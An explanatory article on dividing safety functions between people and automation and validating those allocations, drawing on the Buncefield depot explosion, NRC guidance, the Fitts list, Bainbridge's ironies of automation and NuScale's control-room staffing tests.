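# Assigning Roles to People and AI Systems in Safety-Relevant Operations, and Testing Whether They Can Fill Them

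## Functions, roles and tests: the basic ideas

Function allocation is the decision to give a function to people, to a machine or to both. It matters most where a failure can injure people or do serious damage, as in reactor control rooms, cockpits, cars and hospitals, and lately in software that AI systems help to write. Every allocation rests on the assumption that the person or machine can do the work, which is uncertain until someone tests it under conditions like those of the real job. Most of the methods for allocating functions and testing these assumptions come from human factors engineering, the discipline that fits equipment and procedures to people's abilities and limits.

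### The tank at Buncefield

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing by pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres, at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. A person and a device guarded the tank against overfilling. A control room supervisor followed the level on a screen, which showed readings from an automatic gauge with three alarms set at rising levels. An independent switch higher up the tank was meant to close the valves on the incoming pipelines and sound a final alarm. This account comes from *Buncefield* (2011), a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the two agencies that jointly regulate major accident hazards in England and Wales.

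A function is something that must be done for the operation to stay safe or reach its goal, whoever does it. Keeping the petrol in the tank is a function, and it breaks down into smaller ones: measuring the level, noticing that it is too high, deciding to stop the flow and closing a valve. A role is the set of functions that one person or machine holds, with the authority and responsibility for them. The switch had a narrow role with full authority, because it could shut the valves without anyone's approval. The supervisor's role was wide and seems to have needed more authority than it had, since control room staff had little control over flow rates and timing on two of the three pipelines that fed the site.

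The switch was also the supervisor's fallback, meaning the person or machine that must act when the one in charge cannot. The supervisor was in turn the gauge's fallback. A supervisor's duty as fallback is easy to overlook when a machine takes over a function. The *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), the handbook the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses to review control room designs, tells designers to count this duty explicitly. Under this guidance, people remain responsible for monitoring automatic functions, detecting their failures and taking manual control when necessary.

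At 03:05 the gauge reading froze while the tank kept filling. The three alarms could not sound because the reading stayed below their set points, and the staff usually relied on the alarms. The switch did not operate either. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof, and shortly after 06:00 a vapour cloud about 360 metres across exploded. The blast injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. Nobody died, possibly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday.

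Two and a half hours passed between the frozen reading and the overflow. The time margin for an action is the time available minus the time a person needs to notice, diagnose and act. The nominal margin here was generous, but it was useless because the supervisor had no signal to notice.

The gauge had stuck on and off since a service in August, and Elliott (2016), in *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident*, counts 14 faults in three months. An accident diagram from the JRC, the European Commission's research service, shows that staff had begun to time the filling with alarm clocks. In effect, they had taken a function back from the machine, but nobody had decided on that allocation or tested it. The switch needed a padlock to hold its check lever in the working position. The installers seem to have thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device and left it off, so after each periodic test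 the lever stayed in the inoperable position or could fall into it.

Afterwards the investigators wanted the allocation changed. Recommendation 3 in the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* concerns independent and automatic overflow prevention. The trade magazine Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield* explains that a site should not depend on a person to act on an alarm. That seems right for this function, but people still have to test the machine and return it to service, which is where the switch had failed.

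### Five levels of automation

Automation is any machine that performs a function a person could perform. *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026), NRC staff guidance for reviewing new reactor designs, sets out five degrees of automation.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | Nothing | Perform every task |
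| Shared operation | Performs some tasks | Perform the other tasks by hand |
| Operation by consent | Acts when operators direct it to, under their close supervision | Monitor closely, approve actions, intervene with commands if need be |
| Operation by exception | Runs essentially alone until specific situations arise | Approve critical decisions, intervene if need be |
| Autonomous operation | Runs alone; operators cannot normally disable it but may be able to start it | Possibly monitor, and act as backup if that is necessary, feasible and permitted |

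Tank 912 had two of these levels at once. The gauge and the supervisor worked in shared operation, since the machine measured and sounded alarms while the person decided and acted. The switch was autonomous. Two other levels lie between these. A controller that proposed diverting the flow to an empty tank and waited for the supervisor's approval would operate by consent. A controller that diverted the flow by itself, and stopped for a decision only when no empty tank remained, would operate by exception.

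Consent and exception differ in practice when the person does nothing. Under consent the action does not take place, while under exception the machine carries on unless it has reached a situation its designers listed in advance. The person learns of a situation missing from that list only by happening to notice it.

The main difficulty in the last row is whether intervention is "feasible". Someone who has watched a machine run for months may have permission to step in but lack the information, practice or time to do so. A fully autonomous plant still needs people. NRC staff note that some future reactors may meet every safety criterion without an operator's help in an accident, but that licensed people would still have to declare emergencies, authorise emergency departures from the licence and oversee maintenance. In such designs, the human role can shift from performing safety functions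 to testing and inspecting the automatic ones to make sure they are ready.

The staff also caution that high automation often shifts workload instead of lowering it. An operator's decision or a preset condition can raise or lower a system's level of automation, and in "adaptive" automation the level changes with the operators' workload. NRC reviewers expect a technical reason for each choice of level, such as a required response time too short for a person to meet. Road vehicles have their own scale of automation levels.

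### What makes a test realistic

Verification checks whether designers built the system to its specification. Validation tests whether the finished system, with its real users, does its job. A screen that displays every required value can pass verification, but operators may still misread it on a night shift. Most of what follows comes from the NRC's unusually detailed criteria for validating a control room, few of which apply only to reactors.

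The participants should be the people who will do the work. NRC reviewers look for licensed operators rather than trainers or engineers, and they exclude members of the design organisation, anyone who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews chosen because they perform well. The tests should cover the smallest permitted shift as well as the usual one. Participants should receive the same training as real staff, until their performance stops changing from trial to trial, but they should not train on the test scenarios, because a crew that knows a pump is about to fail is spared the hardest part of the task. The people running the test can also spoil the surprise by unknowingly giving small cues.

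The equipment and procedures should match the plant's, including displays and procedures that a scenario does not call for, because neighbouring controls affect how people use the ones they need. Data should arrive with the same delays as in the plant, and the lighting, noise and temperature should also match.

The sample of events should include normal work, rare events and failures that coincide. In one of the NRC's examples, a steam generator tube, part of the barrier between a reactor's radioactive water and its clean steam circuit, leaks when the radiation monitors on the clean side have failed. Without the main sign of the leak, the crew has only slight changes in pressure and level that could have other causes, and it has to reason from its knowledge of the plant because no procedure fits neatly. The NRC tells applicants not to fill the sample with scenarios that are easy to run on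 a simulator, that can only end well or that follow the "textbook" accident.

Workload in a test should vary as it does on a real shift. Besides high workload, the NRC asks for sudden increases, when many signals arrive after a period with very few. Where possible, it also asks for tests under fatigue, including work on back shifts. Petrol had been flowing into Tank 912 for more than eight hours when the gauge froze, so a test in which the gauge freezes ten minutes after a rested supervisor sits down would have measured a different ability.

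Some conditions of real work are very hard to reproduce in a test. People tend to try harder when they know they are being observed. The NRC also lists the absence of conflicts between production and safety as a possible difference between a test and actual operations, and this difference is serious. At Buncefield, the COMAH Competent Authority found a culture in which keeping the process running was the primary focus, and no simulator exercise puts participants under years of that pressure. A crew that does well in a test would therefore probably do somewhat worse at work. NRC reviewers want a margin of error for reasons like this, because actual performance may vary more than test performance.

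### Testing the person, the machine and the two together

Suppose someone had tested the supervisor and the gauge at Buncefield separately. In the first test, an alarm sounds, and the supervisor stops the flow promptly every time. In the second, technicians raise the reading to each set point, and every alarm sounds. Both pass. On the night of the accident, the reading stopped moving, so the alarms did not sound and the supervisor did not act. The failure came from a combination that neither test covered, in which the gauge gave no sign that it had failed and the supervisor relied on its alarms.

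The switch is a different example of the same point. Technicians tested it periodically, but their tests left it out of action because they did not know what the padlock was for. The human half of the pair here was a maintenance worker, whom a test of control room staff would never have included.

Separate failure rates for the supervisor and the switch can't replace a joint test. If the supervisor misses one overfill in 100 and the switch fails one time in 100 (the figures are invented), multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in 10,000 cases. That result holds only if the failures are independent and both the supervisor and the switch are in working order at the start. The switch had been disabled since its last test, so the real figure was the supervisor's own one in 100, and with the gauge frozen as well, it was far worse. The NRC calls the joint test integrated system validation.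 In it, operators, equipment and procedures are tested together in the same scenario on a full simulator, against pass criteria the applicant set beforehand.

### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose now that the pair completes 30 realistic trials without a failure. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 30 trials the bound is about 10% (the exact figure is 9.5%). A pair that fails one time in ten would still complete 30 trials without a failure about 4% of the time.

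This "rule of three" is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. The bound is one-sided. The usual two-sided interval, described in notes from the University of York, puts 2.5% in the upper tail instead of 5%, which raises the limit to roughly 3.7/n.

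Under this rule, a test needs about 300 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to show a rate below one in 1,000. If each trial is a realistic eight-hour night shift, 300 trials take 2,400 hours in a simulator. One failure among the 30 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 10% to about 15%.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble the work. Thirty runs of one scenario with one crew are much closer to a single trial than to thirty, since the crew learns the answer the first time. Testers who pick mostly hard and rare events learn more about weaknesses, but the failure rate they measure on those events differs from the rate in daily operation. Both rates are useful, as long as neither is presented as the other.

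### What changes when the machine is an AI system

An AI system is automation whose behaviour its developers have trained from data instead of writing it as rules. Its abilities are more uneven than a person's. A licence examination for a person relies on the fact that someone who can handle difficult cases can usually handle easy ones. An AI system may solve a hard case and fail one that looks simpler to people, so its success in one kind of task is weak evidence that it will succeed in another.

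An AI system's failures are also harder to foresee. An engineer can list the ways a float switch may stick, though nobody did so properly at Buncefield. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that engineers' methods for hardware do not carry over to AI, because those methods assume that parts wear out at random and at known rates. Software fails systematically. A design flaw causes a failure whenever the conditions for it arise, and only a change to the design or a similar correction removes it. With machine learning, performance is also hard to measure and behaviour can look random.

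The rule of three survives this objection if the randomness comes from the situations rather than from the machine. If testers draw cases at random from the situations in which the system will be used, 3/n bounds the share of those situations in which it fails. If they write the cases themselves, or repeat a few, the number means little. This is one reason Khlaaf wants developers to define each system's operating limits, the conditions in which it is designed to work. She considers safety evaluation intractable for general-purpose models without such limits, because there are too many possible applications to sample from.

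The last difference is that AI systems change. A developer may replace a model several times during an operation, and each new version can behave differently on cases that the old one handled well. Three hundred trials of the old version without a failure put an upper limit only on that version's failure rate. Testers can reuse the cases, but they have to run them again on the new version. The person working with the system needs retesting too, because someone who has learned to catch the old version's mistakes may not recognise the new ones.

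## Criteria for dividing work between people and machines

The best-known attempt at general criteria for dividing work between people and machines is a list of 11 statements in a 1951 American report on air navigation and traffic control. The psychologist Paul Fitts edited the report and wrote it with nine colleagues. They wanted to determine how people and machines should share the work of a future traffic control system, at a time when computers still ran on vacuum tubes.

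### The Fitts list

The list names six things that people did better than the machines of 1951 and five that the machines did better. Machines have since surpassed people at several of the six, and ordinary instruments and computers did so at some of them without AI.

| Ability | Better in 1951 | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | People | Instruments do better in most cases |
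| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | People | AI does better in many narrow tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | People | Contested |
| Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part | People | Computers do better at storage, and AI competes at recall |
| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a rule | People | Machine learning does this |
| Exercising judgement | People | Designers still mostly leave this to people |
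| Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly | Machines | Unchanged |
| Performing routine, repetitive tasks | Machines | Unchanged for conventional automation, less sure for AI |
| Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely | Machines | Unchanged |
| Reasoning deductively, including calculation | Machines | Unchanged for conventional programs, less sure for AI |
| Doing many things at once | Machines | Unchanged |

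The entry on inductive reasoning is the most outdated. Fitts and his co-authors wrote that nobody had built a machine that could do it, but machine learning is mostly induction. Training extracts a general pattern from many examples.

Judgement has lasted longest as a reason for assigning work to people. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews 123 publications on function allocation since 1983, selected from 8,729. It is a preprint by researchers at the NRC and has not been peer reviewed. Many of the frameworks it covers leave decisions to people on the ground that machines cannot yet develop judgement and expertise. This shared view may be out of date, since most of the 123 sources are older than the current generation of AI systems. The reviewers note that AI now matches or beats people in some tasks that once seemed uniquely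 human.

AI also calls into question the strengths that Fitts's list assigns to machines. The machines Fitts had in mind were good at routine work because they did the same thing every time. An AI system can give different answers to the same question, or make arithmetic errors that a pocket calculator never would. A designer who gives it a routine function because machines are good at repetition may be relying on a strength it lacks.

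### Objections to the list, and a defence

The most common complaint is that the list is too general to decide real cases. Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues (2022), in *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, note that people and automation can share most functions in many different ways. Choosing among them requires knowledge of the context, which a list of abilities leaves out. For example, watching a tank fill is repetitive, so a designer following the list would assign it to a machine, as the Buncefield depot did. But the list doesn't help the designer with the harder question of who should notice when the gauge sticks.

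The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted in 1963 that the facts in the list were correct, but he thought that comparing people with machines was a mistake. If engineers can describe a function precisely enough to score a person and a machine on the same scale, they can usually build a machine that scores higher. Designers who rely on the comparison therefore end up replacing people one function at a time. Jordan wanted designers to treat people and machines as complementary.

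Sidney Dekker and David Woods made the related point in 2002 that replacing a person with a machine creates new tasks and new ways to make mistakes. Someone has to set the machine up, watch it and work out what it is doing. When the gauge at Buncefield became unreliable, staff took on the new task of timing the filling with alarm clocks.

The leftover problem arises when designers automate whatever is technically feasible and leave the rest to a person. The rest may be some monitoring, some data entry and a duty to intervene when the machine fails. No one chose these functions because a person would do them well or because they make sense together as a job. Fitts seems to have lost faith in his own list. In 1962 he wrote that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make one, and he called the result trivial and somewhat misleading.

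Defenders of the list say its critics mistake it for a design method, when it is a theory that explains in broad terms which functions end up with machines. They therefore judge it as scientists judge any theory, by whether it is simple, plausible and roughly right. It does fairly well on these tests. In aviation, robotics and cars, machines took over routine work, while people mostly kept diagnosis and planning. Later methods are more precise but tend to apply only to narrow cases.

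The defenders also point out that the 1951 report contains many of the warnings its critics say it lacks. Fitts and his colleagues doubted that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down. They expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some manual skill, and they wanted people to have active roles. This part of the defence is persuasive. The other part is a theory of which functions have tended to go to people and which to machines. It doesn't help a designer much, because it can't show whether a particular operator can do a particular job.

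### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic statement of the leftover problem. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants. She observed that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable. But designers make errors too, she noted, and they leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

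Automation usually leaves people to monitor the system and take over from it, and makes them worse at both. Manual skill fades without use, yet when an operator takes over, something has probably gone wrong, so the situation calls for more skill than usual. Research on vigilance has shown that even a motivated person can't monitor a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour without missing things. And if a plant installs a computer because it makes decisions faster or better than a person, its operators can't check those decisions as they happen.

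The last irony is that better automation can make training more expensive. If operators have to step in once a month, they get 12 real chances a year to practise, but if they have to step in only once every ten years, most will get only a few in a career. The owner then has to supply the rest of the practice artificially.

Some organisations train people for rare events. Dickerson and colleagues describe how the US Transportation Security Administration mixes training trials into baggage screeners' real work so that they can still spot threats that almost never occur. The US Missile Defense Agency has its control room operators train on a system identical to the real one, since they may never use the real one. Both schemes depend on someone knowing in advance what the rare event will look like. A depot could have drilled its supervisors on a frozen gauge only if someone had anticipated that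 failure.

### A procedure in four steps

*A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*, by Pulliam, Price and colleagues (NRC, 1983), replaced the single comparison with a sequence of decisions. Price described a general version in 1985. US defence rules already required designers to allocate functions at some point in a project, but few seem to have done so systematically.

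**Mandatory allocations.** The designer first assigns the functions that leave no choice. A law may reserve a decision for a licensed person, or nobody may know how to build a machine for the job. Other functions must go to a machine because they have to happen faster than a person can react, or in a place where a person would get hurt. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has guidance on assigning functions, which designers can also use to examine an existing plant. As Kovesdi and colleagues summarise it, this guidance also calls for automation where a function needs high accuracy or repeatability, where an error would have severe consequences, and where nobody could readily correct an error.

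The criterion of severe consequences seems to conflict with the rest of the literature. Dickerson and colleagues found that nearly all the papers on keeping people involved recommended leaving decisions in high-risk operations solely to a person. Both positions can be right if designers divide the functions more finely. Shutting down a reactor when the pressure passes a limit is a simple action with a clear trigger, and a machine does it better. Deciding whether to release some radioactive gas now to avoid a larger release later means weighing harms with poor information, and most people would want a person to be accountable for that decision.

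Speed is the easiest criterion for a designer to calculate. In a hypothetical plant, an alarm warns that a tank will overflow in 20 minutes. In simulator tests, the operator needs 2 minutes to notice the alarm, 6 to diagnose the cause and 5 to close the inlet valve from the control room. The time margin is 20 − (2 + 6 + 5) = 7 minutes, so a person can perform this function. If the valve jams and the operator has to walk for another 10 minutes to close it by hand, the margin becomes 20 − 23 = −3 minutes. Training might shorten the diagnosis slightly but won't shorten the walk, so the function has to move to a machine or the plant has to change.

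The machine needs a second valve of its own, because a faster signal to the same jammed valve achieves nothing. A larger tank could also help. If the alarm then left 30 minutes instead of 20, the margin with a jammed valve would be 7 minutes again. An AI system that suggests the diagnosis looks cheaper. If it cut the diagnosis from 6 minutes to 1, the margin would be 2 minutes, provided the suggestion was right. An operator who first acted on a wrong suggestion would probably lose more than the 5 minutes a right one would save.

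Average times also leave out the slow cases. Suppose the 13 minutes is an average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the times follow a bell curve. About 1% of attempts would take longer than 20 minutes even with a working valve. With a jammed valve the average is 23 minutes, and about 84% of attempts would come too late. If the valve jams once in 50 demands, the overall failure rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 84%, or about 2.7%. Nearly two-thirds of that comes from the rare jam, which a designer who looked only at the 7-minute margin would miss. Real response times tend to have a longer tail of slow cases than a bell curve, so the true figure may be higher. For estimating how long an action takes, the NRC refers its reviewers to a timeline method that was written for fires but that it considers usable in other circumstances.

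**Comparison of performance.** For the functions still open, designers estimate how well a person and a machine would each perform, and plot the two estimates against each other on a chart. If one would be excellent and the other poor, the function must go to the better performer. If both would be poor, neither allocation is acceptable, and the designers presumably have to change the function. If both would do well, the chart shows only a preference for whichever is slightly better, and in the middle it shows no preference.

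The estimates are the weak point. Pulliam and colleagues broke each function into sensing, thinking and physical action, and supplied data on human performance to support the expert judgements. Price later conceded that such methods would need large amounts of this data, calibrated to the conditions of each new design. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning quote him as saying "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will," and they think he has been right so far.

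**Cost.** If a person and a machine would both do the job acceptably, the plant can choose the cheaper one. Sometimes that is the person, because the plant already employs someone with time to spare. Cost comes third in the procedure, but it is often the reason the question comes up. Kovesdi and colleagues begin their report with the pressure on American nuclear plants to lower their operating and maintenance costs, and automation is one of the main ways to do that.

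**The remaining job.** The designer then checks whether one person could do all the tasks left to them. Allocation decisions that are sensible individually can add up to a bad job. Ten small tasks may each be manageable but all need doing in the same five minutes of an emergency. An operator can also have so little to do that they lose track of the plant. Price wanted designers to consider what a person needs to stay motivated and informed, even if that means handing back a function that a machine could do.

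Suppose a machine in the invented plant now closes a second valve by itself. The operator still has to notice if the valve fails to close. To do that, the operator needs an indicator that does not depend on the machine's own report, and then enough time to respond effectively. If the only action left is the 10-minute walk, the designers can't count on the operator as the fallback.

### Dividing a function into stages

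Some of these choices require breaking a function such as "stop the overflow" into smaller parts. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed dividing each function into four stages and setting the level of automation separately for each stage.

| Stage | In the invented plant | A possible allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Measuring the level | Machine |
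| Analysing information | Working out why the level is rising | Machine suggests a cause, operator checks it |
| Selecting an action | Choosing to close the valve or divert the flow | Operator |
| Carrying out the action | Moving the valve | Machine, at the operator's command |

After choosing a candidate level of automation for each stage, the designer considers how it would affect the person's workload and situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow), and whether it would lead to excessive trust in the machine or loss of skill. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how bad the result of a wrong action would be, and repeats the process if the answers are poor. In this approach, machines can do much of the sensing and analysis, but a person should usually keep the decision when the risk is high.

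An emergency response can involve more than this table covers. Dickerson and colleagues give the example of a ruptured steam generator tube. The reactor normally shuts itself down, and the operator shuts it down if it does not. The operator then quickly follows a written procedure to isolate the damaged generator, though a machine could perform many of the steps. Meanwhile, the natural circulation of water cools the core without anyone controlling it. The operator still has to know whether the water is flowing, so the designers need to provide a display that shows this.

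AI complicates the stages because it can affect a safety function without being part of it. To address this, ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from two international standards bodies, sorts uses of AI into "usage levels". In level A, the safety-related system uses AI while it runs. Level A1 covers AI that can make the system's decisions automatically, and A2 covers AI that cannot, such as a component that only checks the sensors. In level B, engineers use AI only while developing the system. In level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. In level D, engineers have separated the AI from the safety function well enough to prevent even indirect effects.

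In the invented plant, an AI system that closed the second valve would be at A1. One that scheduled deliveries to the tank would be at C if a bad schedule could cause more overflow alarms. The diagnostic aid is harder to place because it only advises the operator. But if the plant's safety case relies on the operator acting within 20 minutes, the aid is part of how the operator meets that limit. Classifying it as C and testing it lightly would then be a mistake.

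### Checking the allocation as a whole

Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, aerospace engineers at Georgia Tech, argued in 2014 that a good allocation has to meet five requirements:

- Each person or machine must be able to perform each function it receives.
- Each must be able to perform all its functions together.
- The teamwork that the allocation demands must be reasonable.
- The allocation must suit the way the work changes over time.
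- Designers must choose it deliberately, so that it does not simply emerge from what was easy to build.

The Fitts list deals only with the requirement about single functions. The requirement about teamwork is probably the least familiar. Whenever designers split a function, they create new work, because the parties have to pass information and check each other. When a machine has the authority to act but a person remains responsible for the result, the person has to monitor the machine, which takes time even when the machine makes no errors.

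Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, the final report to NASA on a Georgia Tech project that ran from 2006 to 2010, describes an attempt to measure such effects before any pilot entered a simulator. His team built a computer model of an airliner's arrival and approach and ran it under four allocations, from highly automated to mostly manual. They tested each allocation with four scenarios, such as an unexpected tailwind or a late clearance to descend, three styles of pilot behaviour and three limits on how much the pilot could do at once, for a total of 144 combinations. They measured workload, interruptions by the automation, and the extra monitoring that arose where authority and responsibility did not match. A model pilot can eliminate poor options before trials with real pilots, but it can't validate an allocation, because it won't reproduce confusion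 that its programmers did not foresee.

How an allocation should change over time is less settled. Dickerson and colleagues describe an assembly task in which an algorithm initially divides the work between a person and a robot. If the person then slows down or makes too many errors, the robot receives more of the tasks until the person recovers. All the papers in their review that dealt with keeping people involved favoured changeable allocations over fixed ones, and most recommended letting the person control when the change happens, partly to avoid surprises. In an emergency, though, this control gives the person another decision to make when they have the least time.

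### Do levels of automation predict how people perform?

Most of the papers that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed recommended a moderate level of automation, such as operation by consent or by exception. This advice rests largely on a prediction that more automation improves routine performance and lowers workload, but worsens situation awareness and the response when the automation fails. If the prediction is correct, designers can roughly anticipate the effects of the level they choose. Human factors researchers disagree about whether the prediction holds outside the laboratory.

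The strongest evidence for the prediction is Linda Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It also found that the losses became more likely when the automation selected actions rather than only analysing information, which suggests that the boundary between the second and third stages in the table above matters.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who have studied complex process control in realistic simulators for about twenty years, found that only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students, and that the military participants in one of these four were doing tasks outside their expertise. They added a fifth experiment of their own, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full simulator with four levels of automated procedures. They then analyzed the results of all five with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1, when performance always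 falls as automation rises, to 1, when it always rises.

For routine performance on the main task, tau was −0.82 in one study, 1 in another and 0 in the remaining three. In the nuclear experiment, operators' reported workload showed no trend, and their situation awareness improved with more automation, contrary to the prediction. The effect was large, with a partial eta-squared of 0.30, meaning that the level of automation accounted for 30% of the variation left after setting aside other factors. Perhaps operators who no longer execute each line of a procedure have more attention for the plant.

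The evidence against the prediction is still weaker than it looks. There are only five studies, and the nuclear experiment was unpublished when Jamieson and Skraaning cited it. More importantly, only one of the five, a study of air traffic controllers, measured how people did when they had to return to manual control, which was Bainbridge's concern. That study found no trend. A designer can't infer much about what happens when the automation stops from evidence that operators do fine while it works.

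David Kaber, an engineer who has worked on levels of automation since the 1990s, thinks researchers should improve the concept instead of dropping it. He concedes that individual experiments conflict and that the field has relied too much on artificial tasks, but he finds the levels convenient and thinks they are the best thing researchers can currently offer designers. He wants finer-grained levels and better data, and he counts the car industry's adoption of a scale for driving automation as a sign that the levels are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that 65 years is a long time for a concept to keep producing imprecise predictions. They suspect, as Jordan did, that the concept is faulty, in which case more detail won't improve its predictions.

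Several airlines first defined levels of cockpit automation as a strict ladder, according to a US Federal Aviation Administration working group that Jamieson and Skraaning quote. The airlines later dropped the ladder because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that don't fall into a single order. They now let pilots choose whatever combination suits the situation. The levels are still a convenient vocabulary for describing who does what, but they seem to predict a particular crew's performance too unreliably to replace a test of that crew.

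### The regulator's advice

NRC staff took a similar position in their March 2026 guidance, writing that current methods of function allocation offer no specific analytic tools for deciding when and how to apply new types of automation. The statement draws on two older sources. A 2005 paper on the Pebble Bed Modular Reactor, a South African project, described most allocation methods as subjective and prone to error. A 2010 source characterises automation by its functions, processes, modes, levels, adaptability and reliability. If each of these six dimensions had only three settings, a designer would face 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and no existing method shows which of them are appropriate.

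Later research has not obviously filled the gap. Of the 123 sources in the review by Dickerson and colleagues, 39% described purely qualitative approaches and 24% quantitative ones, with most of the rest mixing the two. Quantitative approaches were no more common in recent years than in earlier ones. Kovesdi and colleagues add that few worked examples of function allocation in American nuclear plants are public, and that most guidance assumes a new plant, while many real projects fit new controls into an old one. The NRC's new licensing rules, known as Part 53, require anyone applying to operate a reactor under them to carry out a function allocation, even though the NRC's own staff think the tools for doing so are inadequate.

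Until better methods exist, the NRC advises its reviewers to look at operating experience and performance tests. Reviewing operating experience means finding out how people coped with similar automation in earlier plants, including what went wrong. This is cheap and realistic, but the staff acknowledge that there may be little or no such experience to review when the systems are new.

The remaining option is to test allocations. Dickerson and colleagues favour simplified simulators, which let designers try several allocations early and collect data from large numbers of people who are not operators. They limit this approach to tasks that consist of applying a skill or following a rule, and Jamieson and Skraaning's results are a good reason to keep that limit. Testing tasks that require diagnosis takes licensed operators and a realistic simulator, which are usually available only late in a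 project, when changing the allocation is most expensive.

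## Three operators for twelve reactors: the NuScale control room

NuScale Power, an American company that designs small reactors, built a realistic simulator of its control room before anyone had built the plant. It used the simulator to find out how few operators the plant would need. In the original design, one control room runs up to 12 reactors, which the company calls modules. Each would generate 50 megawatts of electricity, so a full plant would produce 600, about as much as one medium-sized conventional reactor.

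American staffing rules were not written for a plant like this. They require a licensed operator at the controls of every fuelled reactor, which here could mean 12 people, and their staffing table covers at most two reactors per control room. In 2015 NuScale proposed six licensed operators for the whole plant, and in 2020 it asked the NRC to accept three. NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021) contains the company's case for three and the NRC staff's evaluation of it.

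### What the crew no longer has to do

Designers have to show that a reactor can withstand a defined set of accidents, called design-basis events. NuScale's analysis of these events does not rely on operators. Each module sits in a pool of water, and after a shutdown the heat left in the fuel can flow into the pool without pumps. Automatic protection puts a module in a safe state and keeps it there for at least 72 hours, even with the equipment failures that the analysis assumes.

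Automation also does much of the monitoring. At a conventional plant, someone has to compare several separate indications to judge whether a critical safety function, such as cooling the core, is in danger. NuScale's control system checks these functions continuously, alerts the crew to any change and links the alert to the relevant steps of the emergency procedures. The procedures are based on symptoms, so operators can respond to what the instruments show without first working out what has broken. *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of the NRC's safety evaluation of the design, explains why the NRC accepted more automation than other American plants have, partly because it keeps the work of running 12 reactors manageable.

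| Function | Who or what performs it |
|---|---|
| Shutting down and cooling a module in a design-basis event | Automatic protection and passive cooling |
| Watching the critical safety functions | Automation, with operators confirming |
| Finding the right procedure | Automation |
| Carrying out the procedure | Operators, with automated sequences |
| Adding water after several safety systems have failed | One operator, from the control room |
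| Declaring an emergency | The shift manager, prompted by an alert |

The safety analysis relies on operators for only two actions, both of which add water to a reactor vessel or to the containment vessel around it. These actions matter only in very unlikely accidents beyond the design basis. In the most demanding case, an operator has about 90 minutes from the start of the event, which is ample time if the operator notices the need to act. The NRC's approval depends on clear cues for both actions.

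The proposed crew consists of a supervisor, who is also the shift manager, and two people at the operator stations. The supervisor and one of the others must hold a senior licence, so that one senior operator can leave the control room while the other stays. The third crew member may be anywhere on the site. Another senior operator supervises any movement of fuel. The three crew members have no fire brigade duties.

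### How the validation works

An integrated system validation covers a broad sample of normal, abnormal and emergency events. NuScale also used similar methods in two narrower tests, called staffing plan validations, to find out whether a crew of a given size could handle the heaviest periods of work.

The choice of events largely determines what such a test can reveal. For the crew of three, NuScale started from the kinds of events its analysts expected to create the most work: an accident that requires the crew to add water, an event that upsets several modules, and failures of the automation itself. A computer then drew tasks at random from a list of high-workload tasks, and the testers built three scenarios around them. They aimed to cover 70% of the conditions on the NRC's list for such tests. The random draw made it harder to pick only tasks that the crew would do well, although people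 still chose the event types and wrote the task list.

Some tasks in a scenario are essential to its goal, and others exist to compete for the crew's attention. Observers expect a crew to put off a routine administrative job when a reactor needs attention. Former operators from the design team first ran each scenario in real time to check the simulator and the procedures. NuScale Power's *Revised Staffing Plan Validation Test Report* (2020) also describes how the company kept the scenarios secret by storing the files on a single computer, locking up the printed copies and putting both crews through the same scenario on the same day.

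NuScale set the pass criteria beforehand. The crew had to add water and complete the other essential tasks within the times the plant analysis allowed, and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the failure that called for it. Missing a criterion could have led to more testing. Workload and situation awareness were diagnostic measures, so a poor score prompted questions and further analysis but did not fail the crew by itself.

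To measure situation awareness, testers gave each operator written questions at set points about the state of the plant, how key readings were likely to change, the crew's priorities and who was responsible for what. Operators rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's own performance. In its simplest form, the score is the average of the six, from 0 to 100. An operator who gives 80 for frustration and 20 for everything else scores (80 + 5 × 20) / 6 = 30, so the average can hide a high rating on one scale. NuScale therefore also looked for unusual deviations and followed them up with interviews and observers' notes.

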